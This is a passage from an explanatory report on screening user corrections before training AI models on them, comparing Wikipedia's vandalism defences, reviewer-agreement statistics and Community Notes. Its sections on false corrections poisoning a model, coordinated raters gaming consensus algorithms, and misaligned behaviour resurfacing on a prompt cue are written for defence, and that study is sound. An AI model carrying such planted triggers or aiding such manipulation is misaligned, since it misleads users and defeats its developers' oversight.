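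Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the bot's breakdowns to measure its effect. It went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. During these outages, edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. A smaller share was reverted at first, but people eventually reverted the edits the bot would have caught, so its main contribution was evidently speed.

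The comparison can't include hoaxes that nobody noticed. In May 2005, someone added false and defamatory claims to the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, and the claims stayed there until a friend of his found them in September.

### Automoderator

Only nine Wikipedias have anti-vandalism bots maintained by volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, built Automoderator so that other language editions could have something similar. Automoderator uses a revert-risk model, which estimates how likely other editors are to revert an edit, and reverts edits that score above a threshold. It leaves alone edits by administrators and bots, editors' reverts of their own edits, and new pages, according to Wikimedia Phabricator (2023), the Foundation's public task tracker.

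In *Revert prediction data request* (2023), Samwalton9-WMF asked how many edits such a tool would revert. A colleague applied the first version of the model to edits from January 2022. The table shows how many of the edits the model would have reverted were also reverted by the community, and what share the community kept.

| Threshold | English: reverts matching the community's | English: share the community kept | Spanish: share the community kept |
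|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3,245 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 13,491 | 25% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 50,759 | 43% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 105,494 | 55% | 40% |

English Wikipedia's editors reverted 288,768 edits that month, and the tool would have handled about 1% of those at its strictest setting. At 0.90, it would have handled over a third, but most of its reverts would have removed edits the community kept. Some of those edits may have been vandalism that everyone missed. The data also covered bot edits, which the finished tool ignores.

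The first results from real use were similarly modest. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyse the reverts on trwiki that were not reverted by Automoderator* reports that Automoderator made 39 reverts on Turkish Wikipedia in July 2024, while users made 4,874. Around 7% of Automoderator's reverts were potential mistakes, compared with 10% of users' reverts. But 7% of 39 is about three edits, too few to show that the software was more accurate than people.

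A threshold that works on one wiki can fail on another. Using data from Indonesian Wikipedia, Foundation staff estimated that about 1% of a newer, multilingual model's reverts would be mistakes at a threshold of 0.87. They then tested it on a week of edits to Simple English Wikipedia, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* describes. It would have reverted roughly 500 of 4,508 edits, about as many as everyone on that wiki reverted in total. Staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki.

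In at least two cases, people have switched off automatic reverts because of false positives. Ukrainian Wikipedia switched Automoderator off after reviewing its false positives, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. Eight other Wikipedias, including the Spanish, Chinese and Turkish editions, were using it in late 2025. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, reported that a bot operator on Russian Wikipedia stopped automatic reverts in 2024, after the bot had made 120,000 of them, because its false-positive rate was unsatisfactory.

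In March 2026 the Foundation made the multilingual model available to wikis that already used Automoderator. By that spring only Bengali Wikipedia had switched, and the feature was broken there, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *set AutoModeratorMultiLingualRevertRisk with available wikis*. Administrators choose the threshold. The Foundation recommends that they start high, for example at 0.99, and lower it as they check for mistakes.

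Communities can now also check for Automoderator's mistakes before it reverts any edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow communities to configure Automoderator's log-only mode via Community Configuration* (2026) describes a setting in which the software records what it would have reverted but changes nothing. Italian Wikipedia was testing Automoderator this way in May 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026).

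### Human patrol and bias against newcomers

Volunteers look for vandalism that the software misses. Some watch a running list of recent changes, and others follow pages they care about. People edit about 16 pages a second across all Wikipedias, so patrollers use the risk scores to decide which edits to read.

Thresholds for patrollers can be much lower than those for automatic reverts, because a mistaken flag only wastes a little of someone's time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis* describes how to find, for each wiki, the threshold that flags 15% of the edits the community kept. *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, also on Phabricator, extends the method to more languages. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

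| Wikipedia | Threshold | Share of reverted edits it flags | Share of flagged edits that were reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Simple English | 0.91 | 61% | 41% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% | 9% |
| Welsh | 0.11 | 52% | 41% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |

A patroller on German Wikipedia who reads only the flagged edits checks about 18% of all edits and sees four fifths of the bad ones. A patroller on Malay Wikipedia who follows the same rule misses most of the bad edits. The same score also means very different things on different Wikipedias, so a company that scores the trustworthiness of corrections should expect to need separate thresholds for different languages and products.

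Part of the difficulty is that the models rely heavily on who made the edit. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) compared models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A rule that treated every edit by an unregistered editor as bad and every other edit as good scored 0.75. The older system, ORES, scored 0.84, and their best new model 0.88.

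The community reverted unregistered editors' contributions about 8 times as often as registered editors'. ORES flagged them 20 times as often, and the best new model 9.5 times as often. Without features describing the editor, the new model flagged them only about 3 times as often and still scored 0.84, the same as ORES. Judging edits mainly by their content lowered the new model's accuracy by 0.04 points on this scale, which may be acceptable in exchange for treating newcomers more equally.

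Trokhymovych and colleagues use the community's ratio of 8 as the benchmark, which is reasonable for predicting reverts but isn't a neutral standard of fairness. If patrollers judge unregistered people more harshly, a model trained on their reverts will learn the same bias.

### Review before publication

Bots and patrollers usually act after an edit is public. Some Wikipedias use FlaggedRevs, a system that holds edits by new and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Registered editors gain trusted status automatically after enough work, which on German Wikipedia means at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

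Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared the year before 17 language editions introduced the system with the year after, allowing for existing trends. They expressed changes in standard deviations, based on how much each wiki's monthly figures normally varied. The number of reverted edits that readers could see fell by about 1.8 standard deviations for unregistered editors and for people making their first edit from an account, and by 1.3 across all editors.

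The share of edits that others reverted hardly changed, so people didn't start submitting noticeably better ones. The effect on newcomers was also small. Before the change, about 67% of newly registered users whose first edits didn't reach readers returned within 60 days, and the system reduced that by about 2%. Unregistered users seemed to contribute less, by 0.63 standard deviations. The paper reports that this fall isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the p-value it gives, 0.003, is below its cut-off of 0.00625.

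Tran and colleagues conclude that fears about review before publication may be overstated. But their wiki-level tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations or more, so moderate harm remains possible. Waiting times also varied widely between wikis. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers and a median delay of two hours for unregistered users' edits, while Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median delay of more than 13 days. The Foundation stopped allowing new deployments in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time they required.

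### Blocks

If someone keeps vandalising pages, editors usually send increasingly stern warnings, and an administrator may then block the account or internet address for anything from hours to indefinitely. A block prevents further edits, but volunteers must still revert the earlier ones. It is hard to measure how well blocks prevent vandalism, because a blocked person who returns under another name looks like a new vandal. In 2012, vandals edited the article on the media critic Anita Sarkeesian from more than 12 internet addresses before administrators restricted editing.

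Blocking whole groups also loses good work. Wikipedia blocks people who edit through Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses, even though Tran and colleagues say their earlier research found valuable contributions from such people.

### Reputation based on surviving text

Account age and edit counts show how active someone has been, but not whether their edits were good. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, proposed a system in which authors gain reputation when their changes survive later editing and lose it when someone undoes them.

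Call the version before an edit $v_0$, the version after it $v_1$, and a later version by another editor $v_2$. Let $d$ be the amount of editing needed to turn one version into another. The quality of the original edit is then

$$q=\frac{d(v_0,v_2)-d(v_1,v_2)}{d(v_0,v_1)}$$

If someone adds ten words and the next editor leaves the page as it is, $q=(10-0)/10=1$. If the next editor removes all ten, $q=(0-10)/10=-1$, and if they remove five, $q=0$. The effect on the author's reputation also depends on the size of the edit and on the later editor's reputation, so a new account can't easily ruin an established author's reputation. In tests on the French and Italian Wikipedias, edits by authors with low reputations were more likely than average to be poor and to be undone later.

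People can game the system in several ways. One is to make many harmless changes to pages that hardly anyone reads, where text survives because nobody checks it. Another is to use a second account to make small edits around the first account's text, so that the text appears to have another editor's approval. A patient attacker can also earn a reputation honestly and then use it for one hoax. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) showed that the system can be made resistant to coordinated accounts, but the method depends on everyone being able to see how the text changed.

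Even when nobody cheats, survival is good evidence only if someone capable of spotting an error has read the text. The false claims about Seigenthaler survived for four months. Conversely, an expert who corrects a popular misconception may lose reputation because other editors keep restoring the mistake.

### What rejection costs

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia grew quickly until 2007 and then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) argues that Wikipedia's defences were an important cause of the decline. People who assessed newcomers' early edits by hand found that the quality of newcomers had changed little since about 2006. But editors had become more likely to reject good-faith newcomers' work, increasingly using software to do so, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay.

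This evidence is observational, and people whose first edits are poor may also be less interested in continuing. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline"*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) tested several of the claims on hundreds of wikis outside Wikipedia and found similar patterns. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to English Wikipedia, but the replication doesn't establish the cause.

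Later work suggests that software doesn't necessarily make patrol harsher on newcomers. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared similar edits just above and below the scores at which Wikipedia's software highlights them for patrollers. Highlighting made reverts more likely, especially for established editors, whose bad edits patrollers might otherwise have overlooked. It also made others less likely to undo the patroller's decision later. Unlike an automatic revert, a flag prompts a person to read the edit before deciding whether to reject it.

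The small effect of FlaggedRevs on newcomers also complicates the argument, although having an edit delayed is different from having it rejected. A newcomer can wait two hours for approval and still see the edit published, but an automatic revert removes it at once.

### Reverting an edit and undoing an update

Wikipedia can let strangers change its articles because mistakes are visible and easy to fix. Anyone reading a page can see a false sentence, look up which account or IP address added it, and restore the earlier text, usually without affecting the rest of the encyclopedia.

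A correction to a model lacks all of these advantages. Other users can't see it because it is in a private conversation, and the company may have removed the link to the user's account. Training mixes the correction with thousands of others, and no sentence in the finished model corresponds to it. If the correction is false, the error may appear only when someone phrases a question in a particular way. An outsider who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether a false correction, an old web page or chance produced it.

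Undoing the damage is harder too. In its simplest form, a training step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ represents the model's parameters before the step, $\eta$ is the step size, and $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, so the step moves the parameters the other way. A developer who had stored the contribution of one false correction could subtract it from the finished model, but this would not undo its effect on later steps, which all started from parameters that included it. If the developer also trained on users' reactions to the altered model's answers, the false correction has influenced the data too.

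To remove the correction exactly, the developer would have to restore a version from before the correction entered training, then repeat all later work without it, including collecting new data to replace any that came from the altered model. Restoring an old version alone is quick, but it discards every good correction made since. Training on true examples can suppress the false answer, but the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that bad behaviour can disappear from ordinary tests and return when a prompt contains the right cue.

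Correcting a Wikipedia article doesn't correct the copies on other sites. After the article on Seigenthaler was fixed, the false claims about him remained for another three weeks on sites that had copied it. A trained model can likewise keep an error after its source is corrected, and unlike with a copied site, nobody can update it one page at a time.

### Which defences carry over to corrections

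Since corrections are hard to remove, the most useful defence to borrow is review before publication. Review also suits a model better than an encyclopedia, because Wikipedia's contributors have to wait for their edits to appear, but a user who corrects an invoice function gets the fixed function in the same conversation, however long the company takes to decide whether to train on the exchange. Factual corrections and general norms could wait for review, while intent corrections could go straight into the user's settings.

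The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. Cursor's five-hour release cycle would leave time for German Wikipedia's two-hour review delay but not for Russian Wikipedia's 13-day one. A company that couldn't review every correction in time could rank them by risk, as Wikipedia's patrollers do, and leave the unreviewed ones out of training.

A company could also use automatic filters and, like ClueBot NG's operators, decide in advance how many good contributions it is willing to lose. It could first run a new filter in log-only mode and have people check what the filter would have discarded. This checking matters more for corrections than for edits. If a bot wrongly reverts an edit, the author or another editor can notice and restore it, but nobody outside the company finds out when a filter discards a good correction. The filter will therefore appear to make no errors unless staff regularly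 examine a sample of the discards.

Rejecting corrections silently should at least discourage fewer newcomers, because they never learn about the rejection. But if a filter is more likely to reject corrections from new accounts or people with unusual opinions, the model will still learn less from those users, and they won't know to complain.

Account thresholds and blocks are less useful. They can slow down an attacker or stop further corrections, but a block doesn't undo corrections that have already changed the model. Survival-based reputation also loses most of its value. Adler and de Alfaro's measure works because other people judge the edits, but usually only the person who made a correction sees whether it survives.

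Public patrol is the hardest defence to reproduce, since a company can't put private conversations on a public list. It could publish the proposed change without the conversation, for example by announcing that its model will soon give a different answer about a drug's side effects and inviting objections. Specialists could then catch a false claim on an obscure subject before it entered training, but attackers could file objections too, and someone would still have to decide who was right.

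## Reviewer agreement: what it measures and when it fails

A company that reviews corrections before training on them usually decides which are right by asking several people and accepting what they agree on. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they judge separately and reach the same verdict because it is true.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose a company receives 1,000 corrections, of which 900 are sound and 100 are false. A typical reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the false ones. If two such reviewers judge every correction without consulting each other, their verdicts should look roughly like this:

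| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 585 | 165 |
| First reviewer rejects | 165 | 85 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which both reviewers give the same verdict, which here is 670 out of 1,000, or 67%. Most of that could be luck. Each reviewer approves 75% of the corrections, so two people who approved 75% at random without reading anything would agree $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

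$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.67-0.625}{1-0.625}=0.12$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor, so these two reviewers would look almost useless.

They aren't, because kappa measures consistency between people, not accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two answers have a kappa of 1. Kappa also falls when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of items belong to one category and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of items but their kappa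 is only about 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter's own figure for this case is slightly below zero, because they put the annotators' accuracy where the formula needs their agreement.)

### Why independence matters more than agreement

If the company asks three of these reviewers about each correction, the result depends on how it combines their verdicts and on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

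| Reviewers and rule | False share of accepted corrections | Sound corrections lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.0% | 20% |
| Three independent reviewers, two must approve | 2.6% | 10% |
| Three independent reviewers, all must approve | 0.6% | 49% |
| Three reviewers who always err together | 4.0% | 20% |

If three independent reviewers must all approve a correction, only 2.7 of the 100 false corrections get through ($0.3^3=2.7\%$), along with about 461 of the 900 sound ones. Very few of the accepted corrections are false, but the company has rejected almost half of the sound ones. If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, they do no better than one reviewer. Their kappa would be 1, compared with 0.12 for the independent panel, so a company that chose the panel with the higher agreement would pick the worse one.

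Even a little dependence between reviewers can more than double the false share. If the reviewers share a single verdict on a fifth of the corrections and judge the rest independently, the false share under the strictest rule rises from 0.6% to 1.6%.

The share of accepted corrections that are false also depends on how many of the submitted corrections are false. On an obscure subject that someone has targeted, half of the submissions might be false. Of the corrections that three independent reviewers accepted, 5% would then be false, compared with 27% if the three made the same mistakes.

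### How often paid annotators agree

Early work on RLHF reported modest agreement even among people who knew the task well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that when researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with paid labellers 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries.

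Later projects mostly used pairs of answers, where guessing gives 50% agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 73% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

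In the summarisation project, taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, a small gain for three times the work. The team usually collected only one label per comparison. When researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%. Discussion may have corrected real mistakes, but it also meant the verdicts were no longer independent, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 95% agreement between researchers who had judged separately.

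More recent datasets show no clear improvement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

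Agreement also varies with the question. The annotators for *RMB* (2024), a set of tests for reward models, agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was less harmful. Judging whether a user has given feedback is easier than judging the answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers had a kappa of 0.70 when they labelled user messages as feedback or not, and 0.60 when they also had to label the type of feedback.

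### What makes reviewers disagree

Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements from both collections by cause, allowing several causes per case, and found that most weren't simple mistakes. People differed over the length of the answer in about 40% of cases. In about 20%, the request was vague and the two answers reflected different but reasonable readings of it. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% of cases in one collection and 24% in the other.

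When a request is vague, a user's correction is harder to judge because the reviewer sees only part of what the user knew. Adding reviewers won't fix that, but showing them the user's project might.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They used the same scoring guide, but their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is often the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer is most dangerous.

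In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their scores. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one stressed cultural context. An average of their scores would represent a view that none of them held. With only three psychiatrists, the study is too small to show how common such disagreements are, but it shows that hiring qualified people doesn't necessarily remove them.

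Some disagreement comes from tiredness or haste. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they have stopped paying attention. The decline is not visible in the overall figure of 0.76, which counts as excellent by convention.

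Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the gap to scheduling and end-of-term pressure. Although the labelling tool didn't show students each other's answers, those working at the same time may also have talked to each other, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

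People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in one preference dataset, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical pairs they had rated. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. These errors don't simply average out. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated the requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. If a company added more such reviewers, its average rating would become more precise but remain lenient.

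### Reviewers who consult an AI system

Paid reviewers can now ask a chatbot to do the work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from an AI system. They also cite estimates that about a third of such workers use AI for writing tasks. Those figures are for free text. Fewer reviewers may use a chatbot when they only have to click "approve", since that takes so little effort, but those who do may be harder to detect because a click has no writing style.

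Reviewers can lose their independence even when the company openly provides the AI system. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts with or without suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted so many that the overall pattern of labels moved towards the model's. A model scored against these labels appeared much more accurate than when it was scored against labels from unaided people.

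If three reviewers all follow the same model, the company pays three people for what is effectively one verdict. Agreement would rise, and a manager could easily mistake that for better work.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown, as when several doctors record the same patient's history.

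Their method alternates between two steps. It starts with a rough guess about which corrections are sound, such as the majority verdict. Treating that guess as true, it estimates how often each reviewer approves sound corrections and how often they approve false ones. It then uses those rates to make a better guess about each correction, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the second step, the probability that a correction belongs to category $z$ (sound or false) is

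$$P(z\mid y_1,\dots,y_J)\propto \pi_z\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_j\mid z)$$

where $\pi_z$ is the overall share of corrections in that category, $y_j$ is reviewer $j$'s verdict and $J$ is the number of reviewers.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that works equally well for corrections. Suppose 20% of corrections are false and 80% are sound. Two mediocre reviewers call a correction false, and a better one calls it sound. The first reviewer calls 75% of false corrections false, but also 40% of sound ones. For the second reviewer the rates are 65% and 30%, and for the third 90% and 20%. The two possibilities then have these relative weights:

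$$\text{false: } 0.2\times0.75\times0.65\times0.10=0.00975$$

$$\text{sound: } 0.8\times0.40\times0.30\times0.80=0.0768$$

The correction is therefore 89% likely to be sound, even though most reviewers said it wasn't. This method, like the one in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, can also learn from people who are usually wrong.

The method relies only on patterns of agreement, however, and cannot check verdicts against the truth. Suppose six of ten reviewers secretly work together and give the same false verdicts. The first guess follows the majority, so the method rates the six as perfectly accurate and the four honest reviewers as reliably wrong. The next step gives the six even more weight and counts the honest verdicts as evidence for the opposite, which makes the method very confident in the false verdicts.

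If fewer than half of the raters are honest, no analysis of the ratings alone can generally show which ones are. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that the other raters can imitate the honest ones exactly, producing the same pattern of agreement about different items.

Steinhardt and colleagues propose that the company judge a small random sample of the items itself. Honest raters should form one large group that broadly agrees. If at least a fifth of all raters are honest, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the company can compare each with its own judgements and keep the best. The number of items it has to judge depends on how accurate it wants to be, but not on how many raters or items there are. In the formula they prove, halving the share of honest raters multiplies the ratings needed from each person by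 eight.

The guarantee covers the average quality of what the company accepts. A group that lied only about one drug would barely lower that average, and a random sample would probably contain nothing about the drug. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) looks instead for suspicious correlations between annotators' responses. That could expose a group that acts together often, but reviewers who coordinate only once would leave very little correlation to detect.

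### Paying reviewers to be informative

Peer prediction pays reviewers based on how their reports relate to their colleagues' reports, and the details of the payment matter a great deal.

Paying a reviewer \$1 for each verdict that matches a colleague's can reward approving everything more than careful reading. With the reviewers from the first table, someone who reads every correction carefully matches a careful colleague 67% of the time, while someone who approves everything without reading matches that colleague 75% of the time. *AVeCQ* (2023), which describes an anonymous crowdsourcing system, warns of the same problem. When the final answer depends on the workers' own responses, they may report their guess about that answer instead of their opinion.

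A better scheme also deducts \$1 whenever the reviewer's verdict on one correction matches the colleague's verdict on a different, randomly chosen one. A reviewer who approves everything now earns 75 cents and loses 75 cents per correction on average, for a net of zero. A reviewer who reads carefully earns 67 cents and loses 62.5, for a net of 4.5 cents. That difference is the numerator of the kappa formula, so in effect the scheme pays for agreement beyond chance.

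Honest reviewing is only one equilibrium, meaning a situation where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. Another is for everyone to approve everything. A reviewer who then starts reading the corrections does more work and still earns nothing on average. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because the verdicts carry no information about the corrections.

Reviewers can earn more by all using the same shortcut than by judging corrections honestly. If they all approve every correction longer than ten words and reject the rest, and half the corrections are that long, each reviewer earns 50 cents per correction. If they all paste the corrections into the same chatbot and follow its answers, and it approves 75%, they each earn 37.5 cents per correction, over eight times as much as from careful reading. They could end up using the same chatbot without coordinating, since many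 people might independently turn to a popular one.

The company can make these strategies riskier by mixing in questions it already knows the answers to. Peer prediction is therefore more useful for reducing the number of checks than for replacing them. It also does little to deter a reviewer with an outside interest, because a seller who wants a false claim approved won't mind losing a few cents.

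### Agreement about norms

When reviewers agree about a factual correction, the best explanation may be that they each checked the same facts, as when three people separately run the same line of Python and get the same output.

Agreement about a norm correction can have other explanations. Reviewers may agree that an assistant should never comment on a user's weight because they have thought about the harm it can do, because they grew up with similar manners, or because the company's guidelines told them so. The way reviewers are selected can also produce agreement. The summarisation project kept the labellers whose agreement with the researchers passed a threshold. This is sensible if the researchers know what a good summary is, but it would be circular if the question were whose values the model should have.

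Agreement is still evidence that people accept a rule, though not that the rule is correct. If thousands of varied people accept a rule, a company has some reason to think that few users will object to it, and may have a better claim to impose it than to impose one its staff invented. But a simple majority can be weak evidence even of acceptance. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can leave some social groups under-represented in the labels. If 60% of reviewers prefer one answer and 40% another, the training data can look as if everyone preferred the first.

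### Community Notes

Community Notes, a large system on X (formerly Twitter), uses a stricter test than a majority vote. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. The method, matrix factorisation, predicts each rating from a few hidden numbers that it estimates from all the ratings together:

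$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term $\mu$ is the average across all ratings, and $i_u$ is how generously this user tends to rate. The term $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant, so their product is high when the two match. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms, and X usually requires $i_n$ to exceed 0.40.

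Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of +0.5 rate a note helpful, 10 with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it unhelpful, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for all of them. The average rating is 0.9, and a majority vote would publish the note. The model in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, and uses the line's value at a viewpoint of 0, which is 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 leaves a helpfulness of 0.3, so X doesn't publish the note. (The real model also shrinks its estimates slightly.) Another thousand supporters from the larger camp wouldn't change this. If both camps rated the note 0.8 on average, its helpfulness would be 0.6 and it would appear.

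Agreement between people with opposite political views is a practical substitute for independence. They are less likely to share a political bias, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement within one camp. But according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps its model to a single line to avoid overfitting. Raters from opposite ends of that line may still share a mistaken belief about a medicine.

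This system replaced a simple majority on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after and reports a fall in polarisation, though other things may also have changed during that time. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which notes reduced engagement with misleading posts, but describes the consensus on this as weak, especially for the first hours of a post's spread.

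The notes often appear too late or not at all. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. In Selvam and colleagues' data, which run to January 2025, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes qualified for display, although 60% of individual ratings were "helpful".

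### Manufactured agreement

Requiring support from both camps makes manipulation harder, since a crowd of like-minded accounts achieves little. But the system infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so one group can run accounts that only appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues simulated this on real data and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, at an estimated cost of about \$30 a note. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, so raters can sometimes get the result they want by rating dishonestly.

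These figures apply only to the core model. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes and discounts unusually active raters. In response to this research, X began recalculating scores using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and it holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

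Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down the notes they found most helpful, the algorithm published no genuinely helpful notes. A filter normally removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but beyond that point these raters had shifted the outcome, so the filter no longer removed them. The simulated raters behave more simply than real ones, and the 12% is not a measured limit for X.

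A company reviewing corrections could copy the random selection of reviewers more easily than the rest of the design, because its staff can assign each correction to people who didn't choose it, whereas a public system has to attract volunteers. Requiring support from opposing camps works best for norms meant for everybody, where rejecting most proposals is a reasonable default and a day's delay does no harm. It would do little for a factual correction about an obscure library, because hardly anyone could rate it and reviewers' politics wouldn't predict who was wrong.

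### Keeping disagreement in the data

A company can record every reviewer's verdict and train on the full distribution instead of forcing a single verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models strongly favoured one answer even when annotators were split, whether the models were trained on the majority verdict or on every individual one. A language model trained on such rewards learns to favour the answers one side prefers. The alternative reward model that Zhang and colleagues proposed predicts a range of rewards for each answer, and it was clearly better at distinguishing pairs of answers that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

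Keeping a record of reviewers' disagreements would be especially helpful for norms. If reviewers split evenly on whether an assistant should give blunt feedback, the company could leave the default alone and let users choose. Jafari and colleagues likewise recommend learning from the psychiatrists' disagreement instead of averaging it away. But an assistant has to respond to a suicidal person in some way, so somebody still has to choose between the approaches, and keeping the data only makes that choice visible.

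How to handle disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes into the material, the task and the annotators, and treats some of the variation as systematic and some as random. Disagreement that reflects different values is worth keeping, but if a vague question caused it, the question should be rewritten. A tired reviewer's random clicks are noise, though removing them may not be worth the effort. In the summarisation project, removing the labellers with the poorest agreement didn't improve the reward model, and including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out. Those labellers were trying to help, so the result isn't evidence about deliberate sabotage.

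When reviewers disagree about a factual correction, the correction should be checked. If two reviewers say that a drug is safe in pregnancy and one says it isn't, it is better to consult the medical literature than to train the model to be two-thirds confident that the drug is safe.

### AI reviewers

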